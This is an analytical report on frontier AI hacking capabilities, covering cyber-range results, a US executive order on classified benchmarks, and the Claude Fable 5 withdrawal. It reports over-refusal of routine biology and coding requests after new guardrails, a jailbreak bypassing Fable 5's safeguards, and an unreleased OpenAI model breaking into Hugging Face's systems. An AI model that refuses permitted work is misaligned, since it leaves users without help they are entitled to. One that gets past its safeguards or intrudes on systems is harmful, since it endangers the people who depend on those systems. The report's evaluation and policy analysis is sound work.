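| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | none |

Cooling Tower is a second range, built around the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos failed there, but it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

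When a task is a long chain of steps, small improvements can greatly change how often an agent completes it. If an agent had the same chance p of passing each of the 32 steps and got only one try, it would finish them all with probability p^32. A 30% completion rate would then correspond to a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a 60% completion rate to about 98.4%. These figures are only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often try again, but they suggest that completions can double without skill doubling.

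Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. If two models each finished the range 45% of the time, their totals would differ by three or more in about a quarter of ten-attempt comparisons by chance. Mythos's six completions to GPT-5.5's three suggest that Mythos was stronger but don't prove it. The Cooling Tower results also suggest that Mythos was stronger.

The simulated company is an easier target than many real ones. It has no active defenders and lacks much of the defensive software that companies use, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a monitored network, a security team might cut the agent off after the first such action. UK AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone has given it access to the network. It can't say whether the model would succeed against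 well-defended systems.

The token limit, by contrast, may make the results understate what Mythos can do. Mythos was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money might get more from it than the testers did.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

UK AISI also tracks models' time horizons on its hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes.

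UK AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one would take a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster.

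Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. UK AISI doesn't know whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and the question is hard to answer with its test suite. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after the testers lifted the token limit. The suite is now close to saturation, so any estimate of the upper end of each model's time horizon is guesswork.

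UK AISI can estimate a time horizon only by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges. Without that cap, models succeed too often for it to calculate one. The task lengths are also rough, because the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

The earlier trend looks more reliable. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. UK AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from data on software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. Anyone planning defences can rely on doubling within months, but the evidence for how far Mythos was ahead of the trend is much weaker.

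### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using an adapted version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos reached its score about seven months earlier than expected from the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months earlier. The margins of error are wide, at three to 13 months for Mythos and one to five for GPT-5.5.

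Most of the benchmarks in the index test exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. In ExploitBench, for example, the model gets a description of one of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. It scores points for each kind of control it gains, up to 16 for running arbitrary code. Another test, CyScenarioBench, resembles a cyber range. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on it, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

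Some people had concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement partly to testers using different versions of Mythos. Some had used an early checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. UK AISI's first results also came from a weaker version, so a minister who read them in April saw a score for a less capable model than the one already in use.

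Several older tests were saturated and could no longer separate Mythos from GPT-5.5, but newer ones such as ExploitBench could. Epoch AI argues convincingly that Mythos was a large advance in exploitation, although the overlapping margins of error leave its exact lead over GPT-5.5 uncertain.

### The flaws that Glasswing partners found

Evidence of how well Mythos discovers flaws comes mainly from companies that used it on their own software. Epoch AI counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It will probably rise further, because flaws take time to reach the public record.

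Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of its penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. According to The Next Web (2026), Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in earlier tests. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

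All this shows that the model finds real flaws, but not that older models would have missed them. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and a company that suddenly spends far more on searching will find more flaws with almost any good tool. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be a good deal easier than searching for one, so this is only partial evidence that other models would have found them.

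Mythos's results on curl, a code library for transferring data, are harder to dismiss. Few codebases have been checked more, including by several AI tools before Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did any better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard case because those tools had already caught the easier flaws, but the result still undercuts the idea that Mythos can find a whole class of flaws that nothing else can.

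A fair test would give an older model the same budget and code as Mythos. No such comparison is public, so Epoch AI leaves open how much Mythos improved on older models at discovering software flaws. It finds clearer gains in judging how serious a flaw is and in avoiding false alarms. These gains help because a person has to check every report before anyone can fix the software.

### Senator Warner and the classified systems

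Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects classified networks.

Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. The committee's notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a trade association and three from research institutes. None represented the NSA, so no witness could confirm or correct what he said. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner made the remark while arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. That gave him a reason to choose a vivid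 example, though it doesn't make the remark false.

Partial confirmation came on 23 June, when an unnamed US official told the Associated Press (AP) that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The official says in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this does not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeats the AP's account, so it is not a second source.

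The official's version is considerably weaker than Warner's. "Broke into" implies exploitation, and the official confirmed only discovery. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist* and helped spread the remark, later said it was a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out such caveats. Meanwhile, social media users had turned the quotation into a false report that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

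It seems safe to accept that an authorised test took place and that Mythos quickly found flaws in sensitive systems. We don't know how many systems it examined, what access the testers gave it or what people did alongside it. No one has said how another model, or a good human team, did on the same networks. The test is a reason to repair those networks, but it can't support any claim about Mythos's lead over its rivals.

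### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump had already signed his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, nine days before Warner spoke. Much of it concerns cyber defence. It gave officials 30 days to strengthen federal systems, help bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, and form a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

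Section 3, which deals with the models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The order ties covered frontier model status to cyber capability and doesn't mention a model's rank. This is sensible because a rule that applied only to the leading model would have missed GPT-5.5, which by May had completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos that UK AISI tested. But the order doesn't give the capability threshold or define the term in any other way.

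The order is slightly unclear about what the director of the NSA decides. After the passage on setting the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. This could mean deciding where the threshold lies or deciding which models have reached it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien read it as a power to designate models. The Federation of American Scientists believes the director does both. The NSA helps to write the test on either reading, so the Federation's complaint about concentrated power applies either way.

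Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and they can choose those partners together. This period comes before the release to partners, though the Associated Press described it as up to a month of vetting before public release. If the scheme had existed in March, officials could have had Mythos for a month before the Glasswing companies did.

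A final clause prevents anyone from using section 3 to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but it does not limit other legal powers. Ten days after the order, the administration issued a separate directive barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

FedScoop reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Warner the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety" and disputed that the administration had scaled it back. The voluntary scheme may differ little from a compulsory one for a company on good terms with Washington, but it may fail during a dispute, just when officials want it most. Reuters relayed a *New York Times* report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

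### Did Mythos prompt the order?

The order names neither Mythos nor Anthropic, and the evidence connecting them is circumstantial, though there is a good deal of it.

Officials were discussing the model in public within two weeks of its announcement. FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026) reports that the model came up on 21 April at the confirmation hearing of Kevin Warsh, the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, while Wall Street worried about an AI-driven security crisis. Fear for the banks would help explain why an order about hacking gives so much responsibility to the Treasury.

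A *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes the order to pressure from Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. It says Mythos and similar models threw the administration's hands-off AI policy into disarray. Rosen and O'Brien's commentary says the order takes up several recommendations from an IAPS memo, "After Mythos". The order's plan for trusted partners resembles Glasswing, with the government helping to choose the members.

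Warner gave his public account of the classified systems after Trump had signed the order, so it doesn't belong on this list, though officials may have known about the tests sooner. Other pressures also contributed to the order. UK AISI had seen AI hacking ability improving faster before Mythos appeared, and the order is one of a series on AI and cybersecurity. Mythos probably determined the order's timing and its narrow focus on hacking, even if some order of this kind was likely anyway.

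### CAISI after the order

CAISI had published its DeepSeek evaluation a month before the order, and some officials believed Trump had told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. The order mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only among those the three lead agencies must consult.

About a week after the signing, according to the *Journal*, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally. Earlier, the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI argued for giving CAISI more resources and responsibility, but White House advisers such as the investor David Sacks feared that overzealous testing by any agency would delay new models.

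An assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still appeared in July, so the halt was not total. The government finalised the voluntary framework in August, the month of the order's deadline, but on 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Companies outside the process therefore couldn't read the terms on which others were handing over their models.

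In the autumn CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of another outlet's reporting, reported that the centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The summary is vague about dates but suggests that the regular assessments had stopped by August.

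Staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, which led critics to fear that officials might soften or withhold findings to suit the industry. Nothing in the summary shows that this has happened. The halt began with an instruction from the White House, though a shortage of leaders and money may also explain part of the silence. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year.

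This silence makes the NSA's designations harder for outsiders to check. Readers of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation could check where the gap came from and dispute the weights, but if the NSA designates a model under the order, the public may learn only the result, or may not learn even that.

### The case for secrecy, and the objections

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark should be secret. One good reason is that secrecy guards against contamination, although CAISI protected PortBench from it and still published the scores. The protection also weakens with use, because the order lets officials share assessments with developers, and a company that submits one model after another can learn what scores well on the test.

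The stronger reason for secrecy is that a realistic hacking test may contain material that would help a hacker. The NSA could include unfixed flaws or copies of real government networks in its test, and neither could go into a public benchmark. Criminals might also learn from detailed results which model to use and for what. This danger is greatest with open-weight models.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks and some of the results, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding the threshold, the general method or the error rate. UK AISI published how many Mythos runs succeeded, how many tokens the model could use and which defences the range lacked. These details help defenders judge how seriously to take the result and are of little use to attackers.

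The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and cyber benchmarks do contain mistakes. Epoch AI examined CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known software flaws, and found that about 5% of the task descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. In ExploitGym, where a model must take full control of a program, the test's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws make this possible. Epoch AI was able to adjust the scores for both problems because it had details of the tests. An unnoticed error of this size in a classified benchmark could leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

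Outside researchers might also notice a weakness in the design. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI, points out that older tests of agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed errors along the way. He can't see the NSA's benchmark, so he can't tell the agency whether it has the same problem.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. An official in both roles has little reason to look for errors in the standard. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they belong to the same administration and have no stated power to overrule him.

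The benchmark also covers only hacking. In the IAPS commentary, Theo Bearman argues that designation should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and whether a model can speed up AI research by itself. He is right that a model could be dangerous in one of these fields and ordinary at hacking. Starting with cyber is still defensible, because testers had the clearest evidence of a sudden advance there. However, officials could come to assume that a model that is "not covered" is safe.

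The order's timing leaves a less obvious gap. Companies often use their best models internally for a long time before release, and some never release them. Joe O'Brien of IAPS wants the NSA to test these internal models too. Under the order, a company can ask about a model still in development, but the government's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so there is no date to count from if the company plans no release. Thirty days may also be too short for thorough testing, and a model can change in that time. The two checkpoints of Mythos had the same name but completed The Last Ones at different rates.

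Developers can also decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major companies do so or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly. A Chinese laboratory with an open-weight model has no obvious reason to volunteer, and such models aren't far behind the frontier. UK AISI estimated that one of them was four to seven months behind on hacking. The government can test a downloadable model without permission once it is released, but by then it is too late to choose trusted partners. The briefing adds that a central store of sensitive details about models and their flaws would attract hackers.

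The Federation proposes two changes. The first would bring in outside assessors without opening the benchmark to the public. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision.

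This would help catch unnoticed mistakes, but it does less to ensure independence. The research centres the Federation names already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would check, and the Defense Department, which would appoint them, is also the NSA's parent department. They could probably catch a badly written task, but it is less certain that they would challenge a threshold the NSA director wanted to keep. Bearman instead proposes rules for giving a wider range of qualified evaluators access to the models. That would bring in more independent judgement and spread the work, but it would also give more people access to unreleased models. The two proposals could work together, with the research centres checking the classified tasks and other evaluators running their own.

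The Federation's second change would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The order contains no such criteria, even though early access to a model like Mythos lets a bank or power company fix its software before others know about the flaws. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the tasks in the benchmark.

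## Claude Fable 5: a withdrawn model and the argument that rivals can do the same

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against two Anthropic models. Anthropic withdrew both from all customers worldwide. In its defence, it argued that people could already get the same thing from a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

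### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the first publicly available model in the Mythos class, the tier above Opus. Anthropic announced a more powerful model in the class, Mythos 5, at the same time. Aicentral's *Grounded* reports that Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays an Axios report that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release.

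The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

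The reported trigger was a way past Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found.

After two weeks of negotiation, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic added guardrails that block more cybersecurity requests and send them to Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained that the model refused basic biology questions and routine coding work. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

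### Why officials acted

Anthropic had advertised both models as state of the art on several benchmarks, and Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index that month. But the reported reasons for the directive don't include any benchmark score. The directive covered the two new Mythos-class models but not Opus 4.8, so capability class evidently mattered. Class alone doesn't explain the timing, because selected partners had been using Mythos Preview since April. In June, a model of that class became available to anyone, and evidence emerged that its safeguards could fail.

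The terms of the model's return support the same conclusion. Officials first restored access for a small group of trusted users, then for everyone else once the filters were stronger. Nobody reported that Anthropic had made the underlying model less capable.

This is an inference, because Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. Politics may also have played a part. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version of its model without guardrails against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was suing over the label. A ban by nationality was also an odd remedy for a failed safeguard, since an American criminal could have bypassed the safeguard in the same way. The Commerce Department probably used export controls because that was the power available to it.

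### Anthropic's defence as an argument

Anthropic said that what the report had shown was "widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5", and that defenders used it every day. It has also contended that its own Opus 4.8 could do the same. This is an argument from marginal risk. If R is the total risk with Fable 5 on the market and R₀ is the risk without it, the marginal risk is R − R₀. Anthropic's claim amounts to saying that, for the ability in question, this difference is close to zero. The argument needs four premises:

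1. The finding shows that Fable 5 will give users a certain kind of help despite its safeguards.
2. The same users can get that help from GPT-5.5 for similar effort and money.
3. They could still get it there if Fable 5 were gone.
4. The finding is no sign that Fable 5 will also give more dangerous help, beyond what GPT-5.5 can offer.

If all four premises are true, withdrawing Fable 5 makes almost nobody safer, and cutting off its customers is hard to justify. Anthropic explicitly stated only the premise about GPT-5.5, though it implied the last one by calling the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak".

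It is plausible that GPT-5.5 had the skill to give the same help, because it had matched the first version of Mythos Preview in UK AISI's simulated attacks. But the argument holds only if users could also have got that help, and they couldn't have if GPT-5.5 would have refused the request or OpenAI would have closed the account.

If GPT-5.5 instead gave the help freely because its safeguards were missing or just as weak, Anthropic's comparison reveals a second problem, and the government could have written to OpenAI too. Suppose that either model alone would enable ten successful attacks a year and that having both would enable no more. Each company could truthfully say that its own model adds no attacks, yet withdrawing both would prevent all ten. Anthropic could therefore reasonably complain about being singled out, but its argument is a poor reason to leave both models as they are. The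 argument would have been stronger if Anthropic had pointed to an open-weight model with the same ability, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI can restrict GPT-5.5, a closed model, whenever it likes.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no release looks alarming next to its predecessor. The usual remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed past date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, places a model at the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy similarly sets its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by comparison with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Against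 a baseline like these, neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.5 is a small increase in hacking ability, since the models of those years failed all of UK AISI's expert-level challenges.

The weakest point in Anthropic's case is that it generalizes from one demonstration to the whole model. The newer version of Mythos Preview had done better than GPT-5.5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, so the Mythos class probably had abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. If the method of bypassing the safeguards gave access only to what Anthropic described, those abilities stayed blocked and the comparison was fair. If someone could have extended the method, officials could learn very little about the model's other abilities from a tie on one task. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because the description of the finding as narrow came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

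The settlement suggests that officials were concerned about the model's abilities as a whole. The new guardrails send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could have produced the same result. If so, the fix did little to prevent the kind of help the researchers had obtained, but it made the stronger model's other abilities harder to access.

Anthropic also objected to how the decision was made, an argument that doesn't depend on marginal risk. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants this done through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. This seems to me the stronger half of its case. A narrow finding may justify an urgent repair, but a worldwide shutdown based on a letter without details leaves other developers not knowing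 what standard they have to meet.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Both companies had already written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day.

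That framework appears to be the latest published version. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is not known what will happen to the competitor clause.

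Anthropic changed course more sharply. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, whatever other companies do. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with a set of company plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The current version, 3.4, dates from 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

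| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
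| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated research. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so these commitments would not have determined what to do about Fable 5 in June.

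The table also omits the case that people worry about most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case, but it says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

### The case for the clauses

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world could end up less safe as a result. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

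GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A company that can admit to a high risk without having to stop may report the risk more honestly. This is an advantage, though it is strange for a safety policy to attach no consequences to such an admission.

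Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that the company was responsible for making the promise seem binding. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the piece takes a harsher view of this flexibility, arguing that a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

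### How standards could fall in step

Suppose we could rate safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. If other companies with the same clause did the same, the whole industry would settle just above its least careful member. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk offers some protection, but it is also a judgement of marginal risk, so a series of small reductions could each meet it.

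Misjudgement could also lead developers to gradually weaken their safeguards, even if no company is reckless. Outsiders can see a rival's benchmark scores far more easily than its monitoring or internal access rules. If two developers each underestimate the other's safeguards, both may relax their own and so confirm each other's low opinion.

Anthropic has tried to guard against convenient reasoning of this kind. It defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It is doubtful that a closed rival model would qualify if its maker could fix it. When the analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must compare safeguards as well as capabilities, and must acknowledge if the absolute risk is high. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules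 are stricter than the company's defence of Fable 5, which compared one ability, but they set no minimum level of safeguards.

The lead condition has a different weakness. It may rarely apply, because the leading model changes so often. Anthropic also can't see its competitors' unreleased models, so "clear evidence" that none will soon catch up would be hard to get. In a close race, Anthropic could be ahead for months without the condition applying.

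Competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He argues that the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race for the lead causes others to race too, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

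Events in the autumn of 2026 fit the hopeful view better than the fearful one, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic used the other's releases as a reason to be less cautious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives safety standards as the reason for pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In late November, Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks as well, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

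However, both were near the top of the rankings at the time, when a company loses least by waiting. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and it now wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose ground. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that under its newest rule Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, although Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

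## Kimi K3: behind its rivals and still able to complete a simulated attack

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 became publicly available again. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and it came close to the best American models on general tests. A week later, the British and American testing agencies found that K3 was far behind those models at hacking but could sometimes take over a simulated company network by itself.

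For that first week, officials had only the general rankings. K3 was three points from the top of the Intelligence Index, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, the index's test of office work. It was also the first Chinese model to lead Frontend Code Arena, a ranking for web design. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, called this "concerning" on 17 July and warned that the United States could lose the AI race.

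In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The announcement compares the models on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work and none tests hacking, so the table couldn't have shown K3's weakest area.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, reports the hacking results. The agencies compared K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and with a group of unnamed leading American models. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

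| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

### A ladder with 41 tasks

ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Mythos had stood out, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the browser component that runs JavaScript. The model sees a description of each flaw and the code change that fixed it, so the test covers exploiting flaws but not finding them.

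Older tests often counted an attack as successful if the program crashed. Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that crashing a program is far from controlling it, and that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show where a model gets stuck. They divide the work into 16 milestones in five stages. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control inside V8, get past the barrier that separates V8 from the rest of the program, and take over the program to run its own code. A grading program checks each milestone with fresh random values, so a model can't pass by claiming success or memorising an answer.

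Lee and Brumley tested nine models in May. The table covers five of them and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in the best of three runs.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside V8 | Got past the barrier | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
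| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the faulty code is easy because the fix shows where it is. Models differ at the higher milestones, but the lower ones also earn credit, so K3 could score 32% without completing any attack. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for K3's failure on all 41 tasks, since a model with a 10% chance on each would fail them all only about once in 75 tries. The leading American models succeeded on nearly half.

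In May, though, none of the eight publicly available models ran its own code in the standard test either. K3 therefore lacked an ability that almost no model except Mythos Preview had shown two months earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites K3's zero as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That inference calls for caution, because GPT-5.5 also ran no code in the standard test in May, yet it completed UK AISI's simulated network attack three times in ten. A company network offers an intruder many openings that are easier to exploit than a modern browser.

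### One attack in ten

The network attack was The Last Ones, the 32-step range on which UK AISI had tested Mythos. K3 completed it once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, so the other nine attempts must have averaged about step 15.

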